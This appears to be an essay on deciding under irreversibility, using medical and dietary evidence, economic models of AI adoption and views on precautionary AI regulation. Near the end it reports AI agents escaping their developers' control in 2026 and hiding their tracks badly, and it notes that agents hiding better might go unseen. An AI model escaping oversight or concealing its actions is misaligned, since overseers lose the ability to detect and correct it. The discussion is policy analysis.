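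Researchers still dispute whether sugar was the cause. In *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, Cirillo (2026) criticises a later paper by Zhu and Zhang, who used the same data to link rationing to lower rates of cancer. He points out that sugar intake had already risen from 41 to 63 grams a day before September 1953, because the government relaxed the rules in stages. Official documents also show that babies had a sugar ration, though it was at first for the mother's benefit, so it is wrong to assume they ate almost none. Families also bought 12.6 per cent more butter, margarine and lard in the year after rationing ended.

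In *Reply to Cirillo* (2026), Zhu and Zhang show that their results barely change if they move the cut-off to March or June 1953. They also trace some of Cirillo's figures for other foods to a mix-up of units, although the rise in fats stands. They concede that they described the limits on babies' sugar rations too strongly, though they note that nobody recorded what individual babies ate. They also accept that nobody can fully separate the effect of sugar from that of the extra calories that came with it. They claim to have measured the effect of growing up under the rationing system, rather than the effect of a known dose of sugar. On that narrower claim, their argument is stronger than Cirillo's. But the finding is less useful to an authority deciding how much sugar to allow in baby food, since no government is proposing to bring back the whole system.

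When British ministers ended rationing in 1953, they were not testing a theory about diabetes, and nobody was monitoring the babies for it. Researchers could detect the effect only because rationing ended fairly abruptly and a database created half a century later happened to include enough people born before and after that date. Most changes in diet have no clear date, so an equally large effect could easily go unseen. The finding also came too late for the people in the study, who were about seventy by 2024.

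### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers who cannot wait to see who has a heart attack measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner. A surrogate is trustworthy if, in earlier trials, treatments that improved it also improved the final outcome by about the amount expected. Showing that people with better readings are healthier is not enough, because something else that accompanies those readings may be protecting them.

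LDL cholesterol has passed this check, because drugs that lower it also prevent heart attacks and strokes. LDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood and deposit some of it in artery walls. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients, reported in 1994, half took simvastatin, a statin. Their LDL fell by 35 per cent, and over about five years they were 30 per cent less likely to die than the other half. By 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration had pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each reduction in LDL of one millimole per litre (39 milligrams per decilitre) cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 22 per cent. Ezetimibe, which lowers LDL by acting in the gut instead of the liver, later reduced these events by roughly as much as its effect on LDL predicted. This makes it unlikely that statins help only through some effect unrelated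 to LDL.

The low-fat trial shows the value of a checked surrogate. The diet lowered LDL by 3.55 milligrams per decilitre, about 0.09 millimoles per litre. If the ratio from the statin trials holds, that should reduce cardiovascular disease by about 2 per cent, which is the reduction the researchers observed. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty range around their estimate ran from an 8 per cent reduction to a 5 per cent increase. They would have needed about 60,000 cases of disease to detect such a small effect reliably, and they had 3,445. A blood test could show within a few years that the diet was doing little through cholesterol, which eight years of counting heart attacks and strokes could not establish.

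HDL cholesterol looked just as promising. HDL particles carry cholesterol away from the tissues, and people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer developed a drug called torcetrapib that raised HDL by 72 per cent, and tested it on 15,067 patients at high risk. In December 2006 the company stopped the trial because 82 of the patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of the others. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so the trial did not settle whether raising HDL prevents heart attacks. Roche then tested dalcetrapib, which largely lacked that side effect, on 15,871 patients. It raised HDL by about a third, but in 2012 the researchers reported that it had made no difference to heart attacks or deaths. In 2017 a third drug of the same type, anacetrapib, was reported to reduce heart attacks somewhat. It doubled HDL, but it also lowered LDL and related particles by enough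 to explain the benefit.

Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, yet more patients died, so a fall in LDL does not guarantee a benefit either. A surrogate such as LDL can show only the effects that act through it. This matters even more for diet than for drugs, because foods have many effects at once. In the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran from 1968 to 1973, researchers used corn oil to replace much of the saturated fat in meals at psychiatric hospitals and a nursing home. Cholesterol fell by about 14 per cent, but deaths did not fall. Christopher Ramsden and colleagues published the recovered data only in 2016. Most of the 9,423 participants had eaten the diet for less than a year, which may have been too short for a benefit to appear.

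Drug trials could check LDL and HDL as stand-ins for heart attacks within a few years because their participants were already ill or at high risk, so heart attacks came quickly. Stand-in measurements of the worst AI risks can't be checked this way because those outcomes have never occurred.

### The reversal of advice on peanuts

In August 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until age three. Britain had issued similar advice two years earlier. The evidence was thin, but waiting seemed harmless because no baby needs peanuts. It also seemed cautious, because the theory at the time was that early contact with a food causes the allergy.

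In US telephone surveys, the share of children reported to have peanut allergy rose from 0.4 per cent in 1997 to 0.8 per cent in 2002 and 1.4 per cent in 2008. This increase was visible but ambiguous, because someone who believed in avoidance could conclude that parents needed to avoid peanuts more strictly. The increase had also started before the academy's advice, so the advice cannot have caused all of it.

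In January 2008 the academy withdrew the recommendation, having found no convincing evidence that delay helped. It did not yet advise early introduction. Later that year George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, who had similar ancestry. They found peanut allergy in 1.85 per cent of the children in Britain and 0.17 per cent of those in Israel. Israeli babies commonly ate peanut snacks in their first year, while British babies ate almost no peanuts. Because the two countries differ in other ways, the comparison strongly suggested, but did not prove, that eating peanuts early helps prevent the allergy.

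Lack's team had already begun a trial called Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP). From December 2006 they enrolled 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, excluding those whose skin tests suggested they were probably already allergic to peanuts. They randomly assigned the babies either to eat peanut products at least three times a week or to avoid them, then tested the children for peanut allergy at age five. Of those who had avoided peanuts, 17.2 per cent were allergic, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who had eaten them. Eating peanuts early had prevented about four-fifths of the cases. In a follow-up, the protection lasted even after the children stopped eating peanuts for a year.

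The results appeared in February 2015. Professional bodies issued interim advice within months, and formal US guidelines recommended early peanuts in January 2017. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) explains that most parents could start at home, but babies with severe eczema or egg allergy were supposed to have a test first. In October 2025, Stanislaw Gabryszewski, David Hill and colleagues published a study in *Pediatrics* that measured what had happened since.

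| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | The academy advises delay until age three | |
| January 2008 | The academy withdraws the advice | 7 years 5 months |
| February 2015 | Lack's team publishes the LEAP results | 7 years 1 month |
| January 2017 | US guidelines recommend early peanuts | 1 year 11 months |
| October 2025 | Gabryszewski and Hill's team reports fewer diagnoses | 8 years 9 months |

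It took more than sixteen years to reverse the academy's advice, and almost nine more to confirm the effect of the reversal. The time peanut allergy takes to appear explains only part of this delay, because the allergy usually appears in the first few years of life. The LEAP trial, which settled the question, began about six years after the academy gave its advice and took about eight years from first enrolment to publication. Had it begun right away, the answer could have come by late 2008.

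The 2025 study used health records from nearly 50 paediatric practices to compare young children who entered the records in 2012–14, before the first guidelines, with later groups. epocrates' *Early allergen introduction linked to decline in pediatric food allergy* reports that peanut allergy diagnoses fell from 0.79 per cent of children to 0.53 per cent after the 2015 advice and 0.45 per cent after the 2017 guidelines. Peanuts are no longer the leading cause of food allergy in US children under three, according to WYSU (2025).

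It is less certain how much of the fall came from the new advice. Allergic Living reports that milk allergy fell from 0.38 to 0.21 per cent, proportionally as much as peanut allergy, though the 2017 guidelines were about peanuts. Something else may have changed, such as how readily doctors diagnose allergies. HCPLive (2025) quotes a caution that the practices may not represent the whole country, and a call to confirm the trend with allergy tests. The LEAP trial is much better evidence that eating peanuts early prevents allergy, while the records suggest that the benefit reached ordinary families.

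The new advice spread gradually. In a 2018 survey of US paediatricians, 93 per cent had heard of the new guidelines, but fewer than a third of those followed them fully. If the whole drop in diagnoses came from the advice, and the practices were typical, then each year of delay left about 13,000 more American children with a peanut allergy. The academy could withdraw its advice in a day, but about four in five children with a peanut allergy never outgrow it. Newer treatments can raise the amount of peanut an allergic child tolerates, but they rarely cure the allergy. The advice to introduce peanut early cannot help a child who is already allergic.

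### Folic acid

Dietary feedback can also be quick. In 1991 Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial of folic acid, a B vitamin, in women who had already had a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect, a birth defect such as spina bifida in which the spine or brain does not close properly. The vitamin prevented 72 per cent of repeat cases. The US government required manufacturers to add it to enriched flour and other grain products from January 1998. By June 2001 Margaret Honein and colleagues had reported that neural tube defects recorded on birth certificates had fallen by 19 per cent. Canada, which started the same year, later measured a fall of 46 per cent, using better records that included terminated pregnancies.

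The neural tube closes within four weeks of conception, so the effect of folic acid on a pregnancy is visible at birth or earlier. Doctors already recorded neural tube defects, and few other causes changed at the same time. Because the vitamin was in the bread, people didn't have to choose to eat differently or remember what they ate. The speed of feedback therefore depends more on the disease and the measure than on the field.

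A policy can have quick benefits and slow harms. Some researchers worried that extra folic acid might speed the growth of existing tumours, an effect that birth records could not show. In 2013 Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues pooled 13 trials with almost 50,000 participants and found no significant increase in cancer, but the participants had taken the vitamin for only about five years on average. Although Britain's research council had run the decisive trial, the country hesitated for decades, partly because folic acid can hide the signs of vitamin B12 deficiency in older people. In 2021 the government announced that it would require the vitamin in non-wholemeal flour, and it gave millers until December 2026 to comply.

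## How the best policy changes when an error cannot be undone

A child who became allergic to peanuts under the old advice usually stayed allergic, but doctors could at least give better advice to the next child's parents. After some decisions, there is no next case in which to apply what was learned. In the 1970s, economists began to work out how much greater the expected benefit of such a decision has to be to justify making it.

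Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. The owner can wait and build next year, but cannot restore the land after building. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers found that a planner who simply replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make too many irreversible choices, even if the planner is not averse to risk. An irreversible choice gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called option value, and the benefits of the choice must cover it as well as the ordinary costs.

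In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, applied the idea to business investment. He argued that a firm should go ahead with a project only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of reasoning: an uncertain outcome, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn more. People who argue for delay often forget the last condition.

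### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is worth +10 to society if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Waiting one period multiplies all later values by 0.9, because the benefits come later. If nobody can withdraw the technology after adopting it, the expected value of acting now is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose that one period of waiting reveals the truth. Society then adopts the technology only if it is safe, and gets zero otherwise:

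0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) = 8.55

Society would gain almost twice as much by waiting as by acting now, even though acting now has a positive net benefit (4.5) and would pass an ordinary cost–benefit test.

The answer changes if people can stop the harm early, so that a dangerous technology causes a loss of 5 instead of 100. Acting now is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, which is more than the 8.55 from waiting. Avoiding the smaller loss no longer justifies giving up a tenth of the benefits.

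The answer also changes if the harm is irreversible but society learns nothing by waiting. It then faces the same gamble one period later, worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, which is less than the 4.5 from acting at once. Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only if, in the meantime, people learn more about the danger or the technology becomes less harmful. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that waiting can be better only if people will know more later or the action will have become more beneficial. If a period of safety work halved the possible harm to −50, waiting would be worth 6.3 even if nobody learned whether the danger was real.

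| Case | Act now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and waiting reveals the truth | 4.5 | 8.55 | Wait |
| Harm can be stopped at −5, and waiting reveals the truth | 9.25 | 8.55 | Act |
| Irreversible, and waiting teaches nothing | 4.5 | 4.05 | Act |
| Irreversible, nothing learned, but harm halved | 4.5 | 6.3 | Wait |

When an error is irreversible, even a weak test can be worth waiting for. If the test never raises a false alarm, waiting for it is better than acting now as long as it catches more than one in ten dangerous technologies. But the information has to arrive reasonably soon. If the full truth takes seven periods to emerge, waiting is still slightly better than acting now; if it takes eight, waiting is worse. If each period is a year, an answer that took as long as the LEAP peanut trial would come slightly too late to justify waiting.

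The example also assumes that we know the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance for AI. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses cases in which people can list the bad outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. One response, which an article in Lawfare recommends for AI, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that rule forbids adoption until someone proves the technology safe, even if the chance of danger is one in a million.

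A less drastic response is to ask how low the chance of danger would have to be to change the decision. If waiting reveals the truth, acting now is better only when that chance is below about 1 per cent. The technology passes the ordinary cost–benefit test whenever the chance is below about 9 per cent. So two experts who put the chance at 2 and 8 per cent can both recommend waiting without settling their disagreement.

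Economists have found exceptions to Arrow and Fisher's result in cases where a planner chooses how much to do instead of whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to more of these cases than earlier work did, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

### Learning by waiting

In the example, society learns the truth by waiting one period. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a full model on a weaker version of this assumption. The economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to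 the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

The planner learns only from the absence of bad news. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3. A sector should switch when

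extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the lasting loss from being stuck. With the paper's values of μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, μλη is 0.005, so a year's gain must initially exceed half a per cent of the lasting loss. After 20 years without a disaster, the threshold falls to about a fifth of a per cent. Sectors where the damage would be small therefore meet this condition earlier than those where it would be large.

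Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. In the paper's illustration, the damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A technology that raises growth more should spread more slowly, partly because its potential for damage also grows faster. More of its total benefit also lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, because society would then want to keep the technology even after a disaster.

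In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation can be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. Temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can correct the order, while a uniform tax can only slow adoption.

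All of this depends on evidence arriving at the same rate however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They leave to later work the possibility that early adoption teaches people about the risks or increases them.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people can discover a technology's harm only by using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

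If adoption is reversible, it can be worth trying a technology even when a single period of use has a negative expected value. Suppose a technology yields +10 in each of two periods if it is safe and −100 in each if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 12 per cent. A single period of use has an expected value of −3.2. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is safe, and society continues only if it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.88 × 10, or about 7.9, which brings the total expected value to about +4.7.

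If adoption is irreversible, society cannot withdraw whatever it adopts as a test. In the original example, the chance of danger is 5 per cent and the gain or loss occurs only once. If society can adopt part of the technology now and the rest next period, provided no harm has appeared, the best first step is to adopt 55 per cent, with an expected value of 5.4. That is better than adopting everything at once or adopting nothing until next period, but well below the 8.55 available if people could learn the truth without adopting anything.

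Gans compares the best amount of adoption in the first period with the amount that would be best if nobody could learn anything. He calls evidence that arrives without adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, "lab learning".

| How people learn | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if society would adopt on present evidence; if not, sometimes faster |
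| In the lab | No change | Slower if society would adopt on present evidence; otherwise no change |

The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but may miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour in response. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may make assessment harder and demotivate students at first but later give them new ways to learn. A social media algorithm can likewise look harmless in a short trial but have wide effects once everyone uses it.

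Regulators can also learn from limited tests before a full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must undergo restricted testing, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans prefers small experiments to either a pause or a quick release of everything, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This works if a small experiment can reveal the harm without causing irreversible harm itself.

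### Adaptive speed limits

The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology. It may learn some things by scaling up, others by waiting at a fixed scale, and some only by doing both, as when a side effect appears years after wide use. Scaling further increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if the technology is bad. Nobody can scale it back down.

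The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for a rule that works tolerably well in the worst case.

That rule is an adaptive speed limit: at each date the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap never falls, but how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator finds the cap by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information.

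The first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than the path it would have chosen itself, and the ceiling holds the firm to that path. If the firm knows more, it may stop below the ceiling. A firm that is keener on scaling than society is, and stops anyway, must have found a reason that would persuade society too. Leaving the firm untaxed below the ceiling lets the regulator benefit from that private knowledge without asking for it.

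The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. Many policies look best when an authority announces them but not later, and a firm that expects the authority to abandon such a policy will plan for that. If the technology comes in a finite number of levels, then among rules with the full worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. A rule that rewarded the firm for scaling up, for example, would tempt the regulator to withdraw the reward partway through, since the firm would then be freer to stop early if it got bad news.

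Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the results still hold if harms become fixable over time, provided they are no easier to fix at larger scale. Delay then provides protection as well as information, as in the last row of the first table.

The theorems establish what form a limit should take but not how strict it should be. A regulator who thinks the technology almost certainly good would set a ceiling too high to constrain the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. Their model has one firm and one regulator, so no rival company or country can ignore the ceiling. It also treats a bad technology as harmful at every scale, whereas many people who worry about AI expect it to be useful up to some level of capability and dangerous beyond it. In that case, good results at a small scale would be weak evidence of good results at a larger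 one.

### Repeating a risk is not the same as learning from it

If each try carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 69 tries is about 50 per cent, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 tries, people would need to cut the risk on each try to about 0.1 per cent.

Trial and error normally keeps risk from building up this way because people who survive a failure can learn from it. Suppose the first failure shows engineers how to remove the hazard completely. If the failure is survivable, they suffer at most one failure in 100 tries. If it is ruinous, the chance of it happening within those 100 tries is still 63 per cent, but nobody is left to use the lesson.

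People also learn from successes, though slowly. Suppose they think a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1 per cent risk of ruin on each try. After 100 tries without ruin, they should still put the chance that it is dangerous at about 27 per cent.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a firm can keep going when society, with the same evidence, would stop. While no disaster occurs, the firm's confidence grows just enough to justify one more step. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect this where harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. A fixed ceiling prevents it, but a steady tax on research does not, and in the worst case the losses under the tax have no limit.

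In their 2026 paper, they are more relaxed about AI's own record. They judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. The second reason is better, because an absence of harm is weak evidence about a rare disaster, but knowledge of how the systems behave could reduce the risk of the next step.

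People are much more likely to survive repeated tries if they can reduce the risk of ruin without failing first. If the risk started at 1 per cent and they halved it after every try, their chance of surviving an endless series would be about 98 per cent. To do so, they would have to learn from laboratory tests, near misses or a better theory of what causes the danger. Taking smaller steps, as the Brainard principle advises, is not enough on its own. If someone splits one step into ten and each still carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the total risk rises to almost 10 per cent.

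### When delay cannot be undone either

The best-known objection to precaution is that delay also does irreversible harm. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug, a pause in AI development would lead to deaths that the drug could have prevented. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option on a social question carries risks, so a rule of always taking precautions would forbid them all, including doing nothing. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas teaching programme Ethics Unwrapped, discusses his argument in relation to AI. Sunstein suspects that people who favour precaution feel the losses a new technology might cause more keenly than the benefits they would forgo without it.

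Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, accepts that it often makes sense to give something up to keep options open while information comes in. But *Irreversible and Catastrophic* warns that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. A loss may be irreversible because nothing can replace what people lost, or because it closes off later choices. Lives lost to a dangerous technology and lives lost to a delayed cure are both irreplaceable, so the first idea favours neither adopting a technology nor delaying it. The second favours delay if society can adopt the technology after waiting but cannot abandon it after adopting.

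The models include the loss from delay, which is the factor of 0.9 in the worked example. If delay would lead to many deaths, the factor should be lower, and acting now becomes better once a single period of waiting destroys more than about 53 per cent of the value. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, a loss of just over 10 per cent is enough. The objection to delay is therefore strong when a technology is probably safe, and much weaker when the danger is substantial and waiting would reveal it.

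Gans counts the benefits that society forgoes in each period without the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo discount later gains, so waiting makes those gains worth less. Acemoglu and Lensman count the output lost while sectors keep the old technology, but they add up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to a single household, so higher output in 30 years can make up for a loss today. A patient who dies next year gets none of that later output, and for her, faster progress makes a delay worse. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly therefore depends partly on the single-household assumption, which Sunstein's objection calls into question.

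Delay may also become permanent. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 per cent of US regulations have never been updated. That is weak evidence of error, because some of those rules may still be right. In the example, waiting remains better only if there is less than about a 47 per cent chance that society never lifts the pause, even after learning that the technology is safe.

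An adaptive speed limit should be less likely to get stuck, since a regulator who cares only about the benefit to society never gains by refusing an increase that the evidence supports. But an agency that expects more blame for an accident than for a medicine that was never invented may still keep the limit where it is.

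## The view that AI's errors can be seen and corrected along the way

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that agencies which hold technology back for fear of blame make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new until they can guarantee it will do no harm. He argued that nobody can guarantee this without trying it first, and that a society that follows the rule also keeps the old dangers the new thing would have removed.

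Wildavsky opened with the example of jogging. A 1984 study found that a man's risk of cardiac arrest rises while he exercises hard, but that men who regularly exercised hard had only about 40 per cent of the overall risk of sedentary men. A regulator who counted only the deaths during exercise would discourage it, and more men would die. Wildavsky thought that most useful things combine safety and danger, and that people learn the balance mainly by trying them.

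He distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing a danger, from resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it has appeared. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict. For the rest he preferred resilience, because money spent on preventing the wrong danger is not available when a different one arrives. If many people try things on a small scale in different places, they run into small dangers and learn from them before facing large ones.

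Wildavsky also quoted an objection by the philosopher Robert Goodin, who was writing about nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error makes sense only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them straight away. Anyone who applies Wildavsky's reasoning to AI has to show that AI's errors meet those conditions.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. When an interviewer for Persuasion (2026) suggested that something on the scale of electricity still sounds abnormal, Narayanan replied that everyone should take the technology seriously. He and Kapoor call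 their forecast the median outcome and do not claim to be certain of it.

They accept that researchers may invent new AI methods suddenly. But a method affects most people only after companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity did little for factories' productivity until nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work.

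Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The US software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted it. The need for safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Engineers improved self-driving cars through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and refining the software, but this took more than two decades because they could not safely make each round much bigger than the last.

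Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but they deny that a capable system automatically gains the power to do great harm. People decide what to let it control, usually in stages. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it takes the order so literally that it breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The flaws in a badly designed system should therefore show up while it is still doing minor tasks.

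Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies that cause visible harm to suffer for it. Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. But they concede that social media went differently. Researchers still cannot agree how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, companies have felt little pressure to change them, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Slow adoption gives people time to respond in both cases, but they can do little with that time if they cannot trace the harm to its cause.

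### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Some people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence want to limit how many companies and countries can build powerful AI. Governments could require licences, restrict exports of computer chips or ban companies from publishing model weights. If there were only a few developers, governments could monitor them all. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and argue that it would leave the world less able to cope with other dangers, and perhaps with an uncontrollable superintelligence too.

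They first argue that governments would need ever harsher measures to restrict capable models, because many organisations already know how to build them and the cost keeps falling. While the restrictions held, much of the economy would depend on a few models, and attackers could exploit a flaw in one of them across thousands of products, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to find such flaws, and governments would have less reason to strengthen hospitals, power grids and laboratories against attack. If someone then stole a model's weights or found a cheap way to train an equally powerful one, the restrictions would fail and leave little protection.

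Narayanan and Kapoor would put effort into early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and defences against particular threats. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They admit that another part of their programme, which includes encouraging companies to publish model weights, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so changing course later would not undo their release.

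*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight Institute, adds a warning about the downsides of precaution. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The paper estimates that restrictions on AI can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, because freely available models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. It accepts that this delay could help defenders prepare.

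Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that attackers do not have to wait for businesses to reorganise. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse, and the two rely instead on defenders improving faster than attackers. Their example is automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have been free to everyone for years, and defenders have gained more from them, partly because they know their own systems better. Earlier waves of internet attacks were less reassuring, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the change to AI to go smoothly unless governments invest in defence.

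They revised their position again after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during a model's development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI might improve at particular tasks such as hacking. But they think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents were still far from doing serious harm, and were bad at covering their tracks, when their misbehaviour became public.

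The admission about development weakens the original argument more than they suggest, because slow adoption cannot delay a failure that happens before anyone outside the company has used the model. The evidence for continuity also has a gap. People would mostly notice the agents that hid badly, so we can't infer much from those agents about whether others hid well. Still, the incidents show that people discover at least some failures while they are small.

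### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a version of this argument to support iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for a "tight feedback loop" and a gradual transition, so that people could adapt and governments could make rules while the stakes were relatively low. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person.

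OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that how to make AGI safe depends on whether it arrives suddenly or gradually. If AI jumps from toy systems to world-changing ones, people can prepare only by treating harmless systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, it argues, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing a model helps safety. OpenAI thinks people disagreed about the launch of ChatGPT because some expected a jump and thought the launch made AGI more dangerous, while others expected gradual progress and saw a chance to learn.

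Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The history of GPT-2 supports him, because OpenAI was already combining caution with learning from release when it put out the model in four sizes between February and November 2019 while watching for misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes what seems to be an earlier version of the post, which calls the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the system's apparent power. The current version calls the caution "outsized" and acknowledges that safety lessons can come from it.

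OpenAI qualified its argument in the 2025 post itself, warning that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones and that some failures could cause an irrecoverable loss. If a model became too risky for general release, the company might give it only to trusted users or release the model's outputs instead. Later that year, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI systems came closer to being able to improve themselves.

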